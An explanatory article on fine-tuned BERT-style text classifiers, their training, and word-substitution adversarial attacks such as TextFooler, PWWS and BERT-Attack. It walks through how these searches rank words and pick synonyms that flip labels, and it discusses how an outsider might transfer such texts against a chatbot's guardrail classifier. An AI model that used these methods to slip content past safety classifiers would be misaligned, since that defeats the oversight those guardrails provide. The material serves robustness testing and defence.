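# BERT-style text classifiers and their vulnerability to word substitution

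## What a masked language model classifier is and how word substitution tests it

A masked language model is a neural network trained to predict hidden words in a text using the words on both sides. The best known is BERT, which Google researchers released in 2018. Further training on labelled examples, called fine-tuning, turns such a model into a text classifier, a program that assigns a text one label from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review.

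These classifiers often label more than 90% of ordinary test texts correctly. But replacing one word with a near-synonym can change the label, and researchers use such substitutions to test how well a classifier's accuracy holds up when the wording changes. People who build these classifiers or decide how much to trust them need to know how fine-tuning produces them, why a single word can change the label, and what the defences achieve.

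### Tokens, embeddings and the encoder

A neural network computes with numbers, so the text must be converted first. A tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) uses a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. "Birds" is one token, while "flightless" is split into two, "flight" and "less", so swapping one word can change more than one token.

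Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. In BERT-base, the smaller of the two original models, the list has 768 numbers. Training sets these numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts tend to get similar lists. BERT adds a second list that encodes the token's position, and a third for tasks that compare two passages.

The embeddings then pass through a transformer encoder, a stack of layers with the same design (12 in BERT-base). In each layer, a mechanism called attention recomputes every token's list of numbers by mixing in information from all the other tokens, with weights that depend on the tokens themselves. By the last layer, "bank" has different numbers in a text about rivers than in a text about loans. Because of this mixing, changing one word can alter the numbers at every position in the text.

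### Training on hidden words

Devlin and colleagues trained BERT on about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia. Nobody had to label anything, because the text itself holds the answers. The training program picks 15% of the tokens at random, and the model has to predict what each of them was. For each picked position the network produces one raw score, a logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits *z* into probabilities:

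p(i) = e^z(i) / Σ e^z(j), with the sum running over all the entries *j*.

Training then nudges the network's parameters, 110 million numbers in BERT-base, so that the right token gets a higher probability next time.

The training program replaces a picked token with a blank marker only 80% of the time. In 10% of cases it puts in a random word, and in the remaining 10% it leaves the word alone. In Devlin and colleagues' example, "my dog is hairy", a random replacement for "hairy" gives "my dog is apple". They mixed the three treatments because the blank marker never appears in the texts that a fine-tuned model handles later, so a model trained only on blanks would suit those texts less well.

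During BERT's training, random words replace 1.5% of the tokens, and the model is trained to recover the originals. This may not protect a classifier against word substitution attacks, which differ quite a lot from the training task. An attacker chooses replacements that do damage, and the classifier should still give the whole text the same label.

The experiments on word substitution include several variants of BERT. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT. According to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), its developers trained it on roughly ten times more data and dropped a secondary training task in which BERT had to judge whether one passage followed another. DistilBERT is a smaller, faster version of BERT.

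### What the classifier does, and where people use it

A classifier keeps the encoder but replaces the 30,000-way output with a small classification head, which gives one logit per class. The label is the class with the largest logit. With two classes, the probability of the leading class depends only on the gap *d* between the logits and equals 1/(1 + e^−d). A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 4.6 gives 99%.

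Text classifiers are typically used to sort reviews and news items, where mistakes do little harm. *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text* (Chandler, 2025) describes a more sensitive use, in which a bank runs a chatbot for routine questions and a classifier checks each reply before the customer sees it, to make sure that none could pass for financial advice. A classifier used this way acts as a guardrail. *Single Word Change is All You Need* (Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues, 2024) mentions that such classifiers also screen for misinformation and leaks of sensitive information.

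The large language models behind chatbots can do the same checking. The reasons to use a small encoder instead are mostly speed and money. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT with prompted large models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on four standard datasets. The fine-tuned encoders were competitive and often better, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost and delay. Newer large models may well classify better than those two did, but they still generate their answers token by token, while an encoder needs a single pass.

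*Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) reports that interest in encoders for safety work revived after the 2024 release of ModernBERT, an updated design. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026), a fine-tuned ModernBERT-large returns three verdicts in one pass: whether the user's request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply complied or refused. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that its compact encoder is competitive with guard models 23 to 90 times larger.

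The loss in quality from using a faster encoder depends on the task. In *GLiNER Guard*, Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) timed an encoder with 145 million parameters at 0.019 seconds per request, compared with 0.744 seconds for WildGuard, a guard model with 7 billion. They scored both by F1, which combines the share of harmful texts caught with the share of flagged texts that were actually harmful. The encoder nearly matched WildGuard on user prompts from the Aegis 2.0 benchmark, scoring 80.2 against 81.5, but trailed by 74.4 to 82.7 on chatbot replies, which are what the bank needs to check.

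### One changed word

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes a software toolkit for attacking language models and includes a short example. A BERT-based sentiment classifier labelled "Perfect performance by the actor" positive, with a probability of 99%. Replacing "Perfect" with "Spotless" changed the label to negative, with a probability of 100%.

A 99% probability for the positive label means that the positive logit was about 4.6 higher than the negative one. After the substitution, the probability of the negative label rounded to 100%, so the negative logit was higher by at least 5.3. Replacing one word with a near-synonym therefore changed the difference between the logits by roughly ten. The classifier assigned a high probability to its chosen label both before and after the change, so a high probability does not show that a label will stay the same when a sentence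 is reworded.

An altered text of this sort is an adversarial example: it should keep its label, but the classifier now gets it wrong. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, put the definition in symbols. Let *f* be the classifier, *x* a text with true label *y*, and *x′* the altered text. Then *x′* is a valid adversarial example if

f(x′) ≠ y and Sim(x, x′) ≥ ε,

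where Sim scores the closeness in meaning of two texts from 0 to 1, and ε is the lowest score that the tester accepts.

Without the second condition, changing "perfect" to "dreadful" would count as a successful attack, even though "negative" would then be the correct label. The condition requires closeness in meaning only as a proxy for the real requirement, that the correct label stay the same. Words close in meaning usually keep the same label, but not always. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, imagine a classifier that separates modern from early modern English. Changing "why" to "wherefore" preserves the meaning but changes the correct label.

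Word substitution replaces one or more words and leaves the rest of the text as it was. Other attacks alter the text differently, and results for one type do not automatically carry over to another:

- Misspelling changes characters inside a word, as in "Perfcet performance by the actor". A person repairs the word without effort, while the tokenizer may break it into unfamiliar pieces.
- Insertion or removal adds or deletes words, so the text changes length: "Perfect performance by the lead actor".
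- Paraphrase may rebuild the whole sentence: "The actor could not have been better".

Synonym substitution is a restricted form of paraphrase, as Morris and colleagues note in the same study, and is much easier for a program to carry out. Because the rest of the text stays the same, any change in the label must come from the replaced words. In their example, changing "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" flipped the label that a fine-tuned BERT gave.

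### Three measures on one set of texts

Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 texts correctly. An attack, a program that searches for word substitutions that cause misclassification, is then run on those 90 texts. It finds an adversarial example for 72 of them and fails on the other 18.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test texts that the classifier labels correctly: 90 out of 100, or 90%. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts for which the attack finds an adversarial example: 72 out of 90, or 80%. Accuracy under attack is the share of all the test texts that the classifier still gets right after the attack has tried to change them: 18 out of 100, or 18%. Any two of these fix the third, because

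accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate),

which here gives 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18.

The success rate leaves out the ten texts that the classifier got wrong before the attack. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021) explains that counting them would mix up the classifier's ordinary mistakes with its weakness to attack. Leaving them out can make a bad classifier look better than it is. If a classifier got only 50 texts right at first and still got 10 of them right under attack, the attack's success rate would also be 80%, but the classifier's accuracy under attack would be just 10%.

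Real figures are similar to the invented ones. Li and colleagues ran TextFooler, an attack that replaces the most influential words with near-synonyms, against a BERT classifier for news topics. The classifier's accuracy fell from 94.5% on clean text to 19.1% under attack, and the attack success rate was 79.6%.

Other groups have run the same attack on the same news dataset, also against BERT, and their results differ. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), who devised TextFooler, reduced accuracy from 94.2% to 12.5%, a success rate of 87%. Xu and colleagues measured a success rate of 65.2%. Each group trained its own classifier, and the rules also differed. Li and colleagues let the attack change at most 30% of the words in a news text, and Xu and colleagues counted a success only if the similarity score exceeded 0.8. An attack success rate therefore depends on the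 classifier, the attack and the limits, and comparing two rates makes sense only when the attack and the limits match.

Accuracy under attack can also fall below chance. On film reviews with two labels, where random guessing would score 50%, Jin and colleagues reduced BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. The attack tries many alterations of each text and keeps one that causes an error, so the 11.5% reflects the worst cases the search could find, not BERT's general ability to judge reviews. A better search might find more errors, so a text that survives one attack is not proven safe.

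### The datasets

Five collections of labelled English texts recur in this work. The average lengths below come from Jin and colleagues and from Xu and colleagues, whose figures for MR differ.

| Dataset | What the classifier has to decide | Classes | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | Topic of a news item: world, sports, business, or science and technology | 4 | 43 |
| MR | Whether a film review is positive or negative | 2 | 20 or 32 |
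| SST-2 | Whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative | 2 | 20 |
| Yelp | Whether a customer review is positive (4 or 5 stars) or negative (1 or 2 stars) | 2 | 152 |
| HATE | Whether a text is hate speech | 2 | 23 |

Only HATE is close to the moderation that guardrails do. Most of the evidence on word substitution concerns reviews and news, and it is unclear how well this evidence transfers to checking a chatbot's replies.

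Text length also matters. One word is a twentieth of a typical SST-2 sentence and less than a hundredth of a typical Yelp review. Xu and colleagues examined the adversarial examples that TextFooler had found against BERT and reported that 49.2% of those on MR had just one changed word, compared with 17.0% on AG News. The shorter texts in MR probably explain part of that difference, though AG News also has four classes instead of two. Even the lower figure surprised the researchers, since the attack can change more than one word. They then defined κ, which measures how many sentences a given word can flip, and ρ, which measures how well a classifier withstands single-word changes overall.

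## Fine-tuning BERT to label text

Fine-tuning trains the encoder and its new classification head together. It is short and takes fairly little compute. Nearly every classifier in the word substitution studies is trained this way, though the settings differ between studies.

### From text to probabilities

For example, the input might be a news item from AG News, the dataset with four topics. The tokenizer splits the item into tokens and puts a special classification token, CLS, in front of them. CLS doesn't stand for any word. Its list of numbers after the last layer, *h*, serves as a summary of the whole text, because attention has mixed in information from the other tokens.

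Before fine-tuning, *h* is a poor summary of the text. Devlin and colleagues point out that pretraining used it only to predict whether one passage followed another, so the encoder still has to learn to put the topic of a news item into it.

The classification head multiplies *h* by a table of weights *W*, which has one row of 768 numbers per class, and adds a bias *b*, one number per class. The results are four logits, and softmax turns them into probabilities:

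p = softmax(Wh + b)

With four classes, the head has 4 × 768 = 3,072 weights and 4 biases. These 3,076 new parameters start as small random numbers and add roughly 0.003% to BERT-base's 110 million. Devlin and colleagues' formula leaves out the biases.

### From probabilities to a loss

Suppose the item reports a chipmaker's quarterly profit, the correct label is "business", and a half-trained classifier produces these logits:

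| Class | Logit z | e^z | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 1 | 2.72 | 8.9% |
| Sports | −1 | 0.37 | 1.2% |
| Business | 3 | 20.09 | 65.7% |
| Science and technology | 2 | 7.39 | 24.2% |

The values of e^z add up to 30.56, so the probability of "business" is 20.09 / 30.56, or 65.7%. The classifier correctly picks "business". The cross-entropy loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability of the correct class, here −ln 0.657 = 0.42. If the correct label had been "science and technology", the loss would have been −ln 0.242 = 1.42.

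A correct answer therefore still has a loss. If the "business" logit rose to 10 and the others stayed the same, the probability would be 99.95% and the loss 0.0005. Because some loss remains, training keeps widening the gap between the logits even for texts that the classifier already labels correctly. This probably contributes to the very high probabilities that fine-tuned classifiers often produce. Ordinary fine-tuning also computes the loss only on the original training texts, never on reworded versions.

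The next step is to calculate how a small change in each parameter would change the loss. The calculation starts with the logits, where the rate of change is the probability minus 1 for the correct class and the probability itself for every other class. In the example, that gives −0.343 for business, 0.242 for science and technology, 0.089 for world and 0.012 for sports. The update goes in the opposite direction, so it pushes "business" up and "science and technology" down more than the other two. The calculation continues backwards through the head and all 12 layers to the embeddings. A program called the optimizer then adjusts all 110 million parameters at once, using the average loss over a batch of, for example, 32 texts.

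### Learning rate and length of training

The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment. Devlin and colleagues used 0.0001 for pretraining but recommend 0.00002 to 0.00005 for fine-tuning, to adapt what the encoder has learned without overwriting it. They also recommend batches of 16 or 32 texts and two to four epochs, an epoch being one pass through the training texts. Pretraining BERT-base took four days on 16 of Google's TPU chips. Reproducing any of their fine-tuning results takes at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU, or a few hours on a graphics processor.

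A common way to choose the learning rate is to try several and keep the classifier that does best on a validation set, a collection of labelled texts held back from training. Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, tried 0.00001, 0.00002 and 0.00005 over four epochs. The number of epochs can be chosen the same way. Valdes Gonzalez saved a copy of the model after each of up to four epochs and found that, on datasets with at least 25,000 training texts, the first copy was typically close to the best.

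The attack studies train vanilla classifiers, those with no measure against altered text, in a similar way. Xu and colleagues trained theirs for 20,000 batches of 32 texts, using the optimizer AdamW and a learning rate of 0.00002. That is 640,000 texts whatever the size of the dataset. On AG News, which has 120,000 training texts, it is a little over five epochs. On a dataset with 8,530 training texts, the size of Wang and Lin's version of MR, it would be 75. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) trained for two epochs in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*.

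The longer training did not visibly improve clean accuracy on AG News, where Xu and colleagues' BERT classifier scored 93.7% and Hauser and colleagues' scored 94.57%. Hauser and colleagues also reached 97.31% on Yelp, using only reviews of fewer than 80 words.

### Freezing the encoder

A builder can also leave the encoder as it is and train only the head. This takes much less computation because the encoder needs to process each training text only once. The same encoder can then be used for many tasks.

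Training only a classification head on a frozen model is usually less accurate than fine-tuning the whole model. *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* (Uddin, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches for RoBERTa-large on 11 datasets, eight of them with two classes. With 512 labelled examples, full fine-tuning averaged 93.2% accuracy and a simple head on the frozen last layer averaged 87.2%. With up to 8,192 examples, the gap narrowed, and the averages were 94.7% and 91.3%. On six further datasets, most of them with five or more classes, full fine-tuning led by 7.2 points with 512 examples and by 4.8 points with 8,192.

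Much of that gap seems to come from using only the last layer. The same researchers built a classifier that leaves RoBERTa frozen but uses its top 12 layers and presents each text in 16 phrasings. It averaged 93.8% with 512 examples on the 11 datasets, slightly above full fine-tuning. They had adjusted the method on those datasets, but it also came within about half a point of fine-tuning on the other six. The method saves compute during training but needs more for each prediction, which takes 17 passes through the encoder.

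LoRA is a compromise that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. It averaged 93.4% in the same comparison, so a builder can store only a small file per task with little loss in performance.

### Random seeds and failed runs

The head's starting values and the order of the training texts are random in fine-tuning. A number called a seed determines each one. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT-large, which has 340 million parameters, 2,100 times across four datasets, changing only the seeds.

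On SST-2, which has 67,000 training texts, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 0.3 points. On RTE, which has only 2,500 training examples, it was about 7 points. Each RTE example is a pair of sentences, and the classifier has to decide whether the first implies the second. The head's starting values and the order of the training texts contributed about equally to the variation, even though the head held only 2,048 of the model's 340 million parameters.

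The best run on RTE reached 77.3%, compared with about 70% in earlier publications that used the same model. Some of that gain is probably luck, because the run was chosen as the best of 625 on a validation set of 277 pairs, where 7 points amount to about 19 pairs.

Xu and colleagues' BERT classifier scored only 80.6% on SST-2, while Wang and Lin reached 91.5% and Devlin and colleagues 93.5%, all with BERT-base. Given the small spread on SST-2, a gap of about 11 points is far too large for an unlucky seed to explain. The data split or the training may be the cause, but either way Xu and colleagues' SST-2 results call for more caution than their AG News results.

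On the small datasets, some runs failed completely, ending up about as accurate as always giving the most common label. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, found that such runs can be identified by their training loss. A classifier that assigns 50% to each of two classes has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69, and the failed runs stayed near that value throughout training. For four equally common classes, the corresponding loss is ln 4, or 1.39. If the loss stays at that level and almost every validation text gets the same label, the run has learned nothing. Poor runs often stand out early, so Dodge and colleagues recommend stopping them and using the computation for other seeds.

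Researchers had mostly blamed these failures on small datasets and on the encoder forgetting what it had learned in pretraining. Mosbach and colleagues tested both explanations.

To test the effect of dataset size, they cut three datasets to 1,000 examples each. Training for the usual three epochs then produced many more failures, but the failures almost disappeared when they trained on the same 1,000 examples for as many steps as the full dataset would have taken. The small number of training steps therefore caused most of the failures.

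Forgetting occurred in the failed runs, mainly in the top 10 or so of BERT-large's 24 layers, and to a lesser degree in the successful ones. Since the failed runs had not learned the new task, the researchers concluded that forgetting was a result of the failure and not its cause.

Their own explanation is vanishing gradients. In a failed run the training signal is large in the top layers and close to zero in the lower ones, so most of the encoder hardly changes. One contributing factor was a detail of the original BERT recipe. The optimizer Adam keeps running averages that start at zero, and its standard version corrects for this by multiplying the learning rate at step *t* by

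√(1 − 0.999^t) / (1 − 0.9^t).

Adam's bias correction multiplies the learning rate by 0.15 at step 10 and by 0.80 at step 1,000. BERT's developers left it out, which made the early training steps several times larger than Adam's designers intended.

Mosbach and colleagues restored the optimizer's correction, kept the learning rate at 0.00002 and trained for 20 epochs. The learning rate rose from zero over the first tenth of training, then fell back to zero. Over 25 seeds, mean accuracy on RTE rose from 50.9% to 67.3%, and the standard deviation fell from 4.5 to 2.7 points. Longer training did not make the classifiers worse on new texts, even once the training loss was close to zero. *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (2020) also attributes the instability to the altered optimizer and the fixed, short training, and adds that BERT's top layers are a bad starting point for new tasks. The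 corrected optimizer was part of the default setup by the time of *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning* (2023), a study of 20 seeds per model.

These findings concern the large versions of these encoders on small datasets. Mosbach and colleagues saw no such instability in BERT-base, which most word substitution experiments use. However, in Uddin and colleagues' 2026 comparison, some LoRA runs on one dataset still ended up predicting the same label for every input.

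Classifiers from different runs of the same recipe can have the same accuracy, say 94%, and still mislabel different texts. An adversarial example that fools one may therefore fail against another, so testing a single run gives better evidence about that classifier than about the recipe.

### Reading the label from a predicted word

A builder can reuse the pretrained model's output layer, which predicts hidden words, instead of adding a new head. To classify a film review, a program appends a template such as "It was ___." and compares the logits of two label words for the blank, such as "great" for positive and "terrible" for negative. If "great" has a logit of 7.1 and "terrible" 5.1, softmax over these two gives the positive label a probability of 88%. The method adds no parameters, and the model has already learned much about which words fit the blank from pretraining. Fine-tuning works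 as before, with the loss computed on the label words.

Fine-tuning through a template rarely hurts, but it helps mainly when labelled examples are scarce. In Uddin and colleagues' tests on the 11 datasets, it beat the ordinary head by nearly 6 points with 16 labelled examples per class. The lead was 0.6 points with 512 examples in total and 0.4 with up to 8,192. On the six other datasets, it stayed at about one point for both sizes.

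Templates need a single-token label word for each class, which is hard to find for a class like "science and technology". Swapping one label word for another of similar meaning can also change results considerably, as Clavié, Cooper and Warner (2025), in *It's All in The [MASK]*, note in their review of earlier work.

Their own approach is closer to how people use chatbots. The input contains an instruction, the text and a list of possible answers, and the model fills one blank with its choice, which can be a letter such as "A" or "B". They trained ModernBERT-large, an encoder with 395 million parameters, on 20 million examples of many tasks in this format. The model can then attempt a new classification task without any labelled examples. Its results were uneven. It scored 85.5 at recognising research impact statements that mention AI safety risks, on a test of only 50 statements, but 53.3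 at spotting reports of harmful drug reactions.

They then fine-tuned this model on seven full datasets and compared it with an ordinary ModernBERT-large with a classification head. The averages were almost equal, 84.7 and 84.4. The ordinary head scored higher on SST-2 (97.1 to 96.2), while word prediction scored higher on SST-5 (61.1 to 59.3), which grades the same kind of sentence on five levels. The word-prediction model had already been trained on 20 million extra examples, so the difference in averages may not come from the output layer.

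The choice of encoder mattered much more when there were no labelled examples. After the same instruction training, RoBERTa-large averaged 26.4 on four tests and ModernBERT-large averaged 47.8. Clavié and colleagues attribute the gap mostly to ModernBERT's larger and more varied training data. Older encoders can still do well with templates written for the task. Uddin and colleagues averaged 87% on the 11 datasets using a frozen RoBERTa-large with no trained head, although they had used labelled validation texts to pick some of the templates.

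### Choosing an encoder

Wang and Lin fine-tuned three encoders on the same film review data. DeBERTa, the largest of them, is a later design from Microsoft.

| Encoder | Parameters | Clean accuracy on SST-2 | Clean accuracy on MR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 109 million | 91.5% | 85.6% |
| RoBERTa-base | 124 million | 93.8% | 88.7% |
| DeBERTa-base | 184 million | 95.2% | 90.7% |

In Valdes Gonzalez's tests, however, BERT beat RoBERTa on SST-2 by 0.8 points. One plausible explanation is that RoBERTa's longer pretraining helps most when there are fewer labeled texts, since Valdes Gonzalez trained on about 47,000 texts and Wang and Lin on 6,920.

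DistilBERT scored within one point of BERT on all four of Valdes Gonzalez's datasets, and on the three with directly comparable timings it took between half and two thirds as long. For a classifier that checks many short texts, the time saved is often worth the small loss in score.

ModernBERT accepts about 8,000 tokens at once, compared with 512 for BERT and RoBERTa, so it suits long documents. On short news items, it is only slightly more accurate. Clavié and colleagues' ModernBERT-large scored 95.3% on AG News, less than one percentage point above Hauser and colleagues' much smaller BERT-base. An encoder that is more accurate on ordinary text may also be no less vulnerable to word substitution.

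### Fine-tuned encoders and large generative models

The main alternative is to describe the labels in a prompt and ask a large language model to choose one. Valdes Gonzalez's February 2026 comparison covered four datasets, including IMDB (long film reviews) and DBPedia (encyclopedia entries in 14 categories). The scores are F1, averaged over the classes. The costs are per million texts and span all the models tested.

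| Dataset | Best encoder | Best prompted model | Cost, encoders | Cost, prompted models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 94.8 | 96.5 | $12–33 | $843–2,120 |
| SST-2 | 94.4 | 94.4 | $5–8 | $192–600 |
| AG News | 94.6 | 91.4 | $6–10 | $276–1,272 |
| DBPedia | 99.4 | 98.8 | $7–11 | $463–2,702 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best prompted model in every row. It did relatively well on sentiment, where the labels mean much the same thing in every dataset, and worst on AG News, where the line between "business" and "science and technology" is partly a convention of the dataset. A prompt can convey only some of the conventions that an encoder learns from thousands of labelled examples.

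The costs exclude labelling and training and assume a constantly busy server. The encoders were also not always faster, since RoBERTa running on ordinary processors took a median of 0.62 seconds on the long IMDB reviews, compared with 0.34 for GPT-4o.

Later comparisons mostly favor encoders too, but less clearly where the generative model is strong. In *Comparing BERT Sentence-Pair Classification and Few-Shot LLM Prompting* (2026), a study of German climate news, BERT trained on thousands of examples beat a generative model that had eight examples in its prompt, even though the generative model could read the whole article. *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?* (2026) tested whether models can identify why a scientific paper cites another. Fine-tuned encoders beat gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open-weight model, on both datasets, but encoders with frozen weights did not reliably beat it.

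Fine-tuned encoders lose their accuracy advantage against a current top model. In *NEPSEE* (October 2026), a test of sentiment in Nepali sentences, Claude Opus 5.5 with no training examples scored 0.019 higher than NepBERTa, a fine-tuned Nepali encoder. The confidence interval for the difference (95%, if the usual convention applies) ran from −0.015 to 0.051, so the two were effectively level. A team without labelled data would now do well to start with a strong generative model and consider an encoder once it has a few thousand labels and a large volume of text.

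Control is another reason to choose an encoder. The provider of a hosted model can change it without notice, and many hosted services do not return usable probabilities for each label. A fine-tuned encoder keeps the same weights until its owner replaces them, and the owner can inspect its logits. Thorough testing is also affordable, because running a million altered texts through the encoder costs roughly as much as a meal.

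## Searching for substitutions that change the label

A review of 20 words, each with 50 possible replacements, has 51^20 possible versions, or about 10^34. No program can try them all. Word substitution attacks therefore test only a small fraction of them and use the classifier's output to choose which substitutions to try.

Most of the attacks in use date from 2019 to 2021, but researchers still treat them as the standard test. *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025) relies on PWWS, an attack from 2019. In *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026) tested five BERT-style models on Arabic tweets with the same basic method, which ranks words by influence and alters the top ones first. One of their attacks, which alters conjunctions, lowered accuracy by up to 58%.

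Di Jin, who led the work on TextFooler, explained in MIT News' *Hey Alexa! Sorry I fooled you* that such programs are built because people have to examine attacks before they can build a defence.

### The parts of an attack

Nearly every word-level attack combines four parts:

- A ranking of the words by their influence on the label, so that the program can change the most influential ones first.
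- A source of replacements, such as a dictionary of synonyms.
- Constraints, which reject replacements that seem to change the meaning or break the grammar.
- A stopping rule. The attack succeeds as soon as the label changes, and fails when it runs out of words or reaches a limit on changes.

The TextAttack toolkit divides attacks into a goal, constraints, a transformation and a search method, so a tester can swap one part and keep the others. The toolkit's version of an attack can differ from the published one, so their results may not be directly comparable.

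Attacks also differ in the access they need. A2T uses gradients, so it needs the classifier's weights. TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack, BAE and CLARE need only the probabilities or logits that the classifier returns for each text they submit, and each submission counts as a query. Some later attacks need only the label, including TextHoaxer and TextHacker, both from 2022 (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026, *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*). Label-only attacks typically start from a heavily altered text that already gets the wrong label, then restore as much of the original as they can.

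Someone testing their own classifier has all of this access. An outsider facing a chatbot's guardrail may see only whether a reply gets through. The outsider could attack a similar classifier and reuse the successful texts on the guardrail, but this works much less well. In *BERT-ATTACK*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) created adversarial film reviews against BERT-base and gave them to BERT-large, which still classified 86% of them correctly.

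### TextFooler on one sentence

Jin and colleagues give this example from MR, the film review dataset: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." TextFooler changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", which changed the label from negative to positive. The classifier was an LSTM, an older type of network, but the attack works the same way on BERT. The probabilities below are made up to illustrate the steps.

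TextFooler measures each word's importance by deleting that word alone and querying the classifier again. The importance score is the fall in the probability of the correct label. If the deletion changes the predicted label, TextFooler adds the rise in the probability of the new label.

| Deleted word | Probability of "negative" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| contrived | 0.40 | 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10 |
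| estranged | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| totally | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| situations | 0.88 | 0.07 |

After removing stop words such as "the" and "in" from the list, the program starts with "contrived":

1. It looks up the 50 words with the most similar vectors and keeps those with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.
2. It discards words that are a different part of speech.
3. It puts each remaining word into the sentence and discards it if the whole sentence becomes too dissimilar.
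4. It queries the classifier with each surviving version.

If any version changes the label, TextFooler returns the one most similar to the original sentence and stops. Otherwise it keeps the replacement that most lowers the probability of the correct label and moves on to the next word. Here "engineered" might lower the probability of "negative" to 0.74. If no candidate for "estranged" lowers it further, that word stays. Then "fully" could lower it to 0.58 and "circumstances" to 0.43, which changes the label to positive.

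The search queries the classifier once per word to rank the words, then once for each surviving candidate. Against BERT, Jin and colleagues counted an average of 166 queries per text on MR and 357 on AG News.

Ranking words by influence matters a great deal when the number of changes is limited. When Jin and colleagues had the program pick words at random while changing the same share of words, BERT's accuracy under attack on AG News was 80.8% instead of 12.5%. Li, Ma and colleagues ran a similar test of BERT-Attack but let the number of changes vary. On MNLI, where the classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another, random order still reduced accuracy from 85.1% to 20.2%, compared with 7.9% for ranked order, but it changed 12.2% of the words instead of 8.8%. A classifier is therefore vulnerable to changes beyond the most influential words, though starting with those makes the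 attack more effective and requires fewer changes.

### Two measures of similarity

TextFooler's checks on meaning both use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers *u* and *v*:

cos(u, v) = Σ u(i)v(i) / (√Σ u(i)² × √Σ v(i)²)

It is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Attacks compare words using counter-fitted word vectors. Ordinary embeddings are a poor guide to synonyms because words like "good" and "bad" appear in much the same contexts and so get similar vectors. Counter-fitting adjusts existing vectors using lists of synonyms and antonyms, pulling synonyms together and pushing antonyms apart. According to Hauser and colleagues, perfect synonyms would ideally have a cosine similarity of 1 and perfect antonyms a cosine similarity of 0.

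Each word has the same counter-fitted vector in every sentence. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) gives the example "The restaurant service was poor", where comparing these vectors might yield "broke" as a substitute for "poor".

To compare whole texts, attacks use the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), a network that turns a text into a single vector. USE takes context into account, but replacing one word may barely change the vector of a long text. In Jin and colleagues' text classification results, the share of changed words explained 94% of the variation in USE similarity. USE similarity may therefore be a poor measure of whether a particular replacement was good.

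Some studies convert the angle θ between the vectors to an angular similarity, 1 − θ/π. *Lost In Translation* (2023), for example, sets its threshold at 0.84 on this scale, which is equivalent to a cosine similarity of about 0.88. A threshold is therefore only meaningful if the scale is known.

### Other sources of replacements

Probability weighted word saliency (PWWS) replaces words with synonyms from WordNet, a large database of English words. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) also let it swap names, for example one place for another. The replacement is the most frequent name of the same type that never occurs in texts of the correct class.

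PWWS finds the best replacement for every word before it decides on an order. Let ΔP(i) be the fall in the probability of the correct label when the best replacement takes the place of word *i*. Let S(i) be the word's saliency, the fall when an unknown word takes its place. The words with the highest scores H(i) go first:

H(i) = ΔP(i) × e^S(i) / Σ e^S(j)

A word with a saliency of 0.4 gets only 1.5 times the weight of a word with a saliency of zero, so the order depends mostly on ΔP.

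Ren and colleagues tested PWWS on older networks. Hauser and colleagues later ran it against BERT and measured success rates of 65.0% on AG News and 92.2% on Yelp. PWWS relies on WordNet to preserve meaning and has no similarity threshold.

BERT-Attack uses the original BERT, a masked language model, to propose replacements. It first ranks the words in the text by hiding each one and measuring how far the correct label's logit falls. It then passes the intact text through BERT once and takes the highest-scoring words at each position as candidates (48 in the TextAttack version). Li, Ma and colleagues left the words visible for this step because BERT could otherwise propose a word that fits the sentence but changes its meaning, such as "dog" for "cat" in "I like the cat". BERT doesn't distinguish synonyms from antonyms, so for sentiment tasks the attack also uses a dictionary to filter out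 antonyms.

On AG News, Li, Ma and colleagues used BERT-Attack to reduce BERT's accuracy to 10.6%, with 213 queries per text and 15.4% of the words changed. They report that TextFooler reduced it to 12.5%, with 357 queries and 22.0% of the words changed. They also report that BERT-Attack took 16 seconds per long film review, compared with 42 for TextFooler. However, the TextAttack documentation describes its version of BERT-Attack as "super slow". This is probably because of words that the tokenizer splits into pieces. With 48 options per piece, a word in three pieces has 110,592 combinations, and BERT has to score them all.

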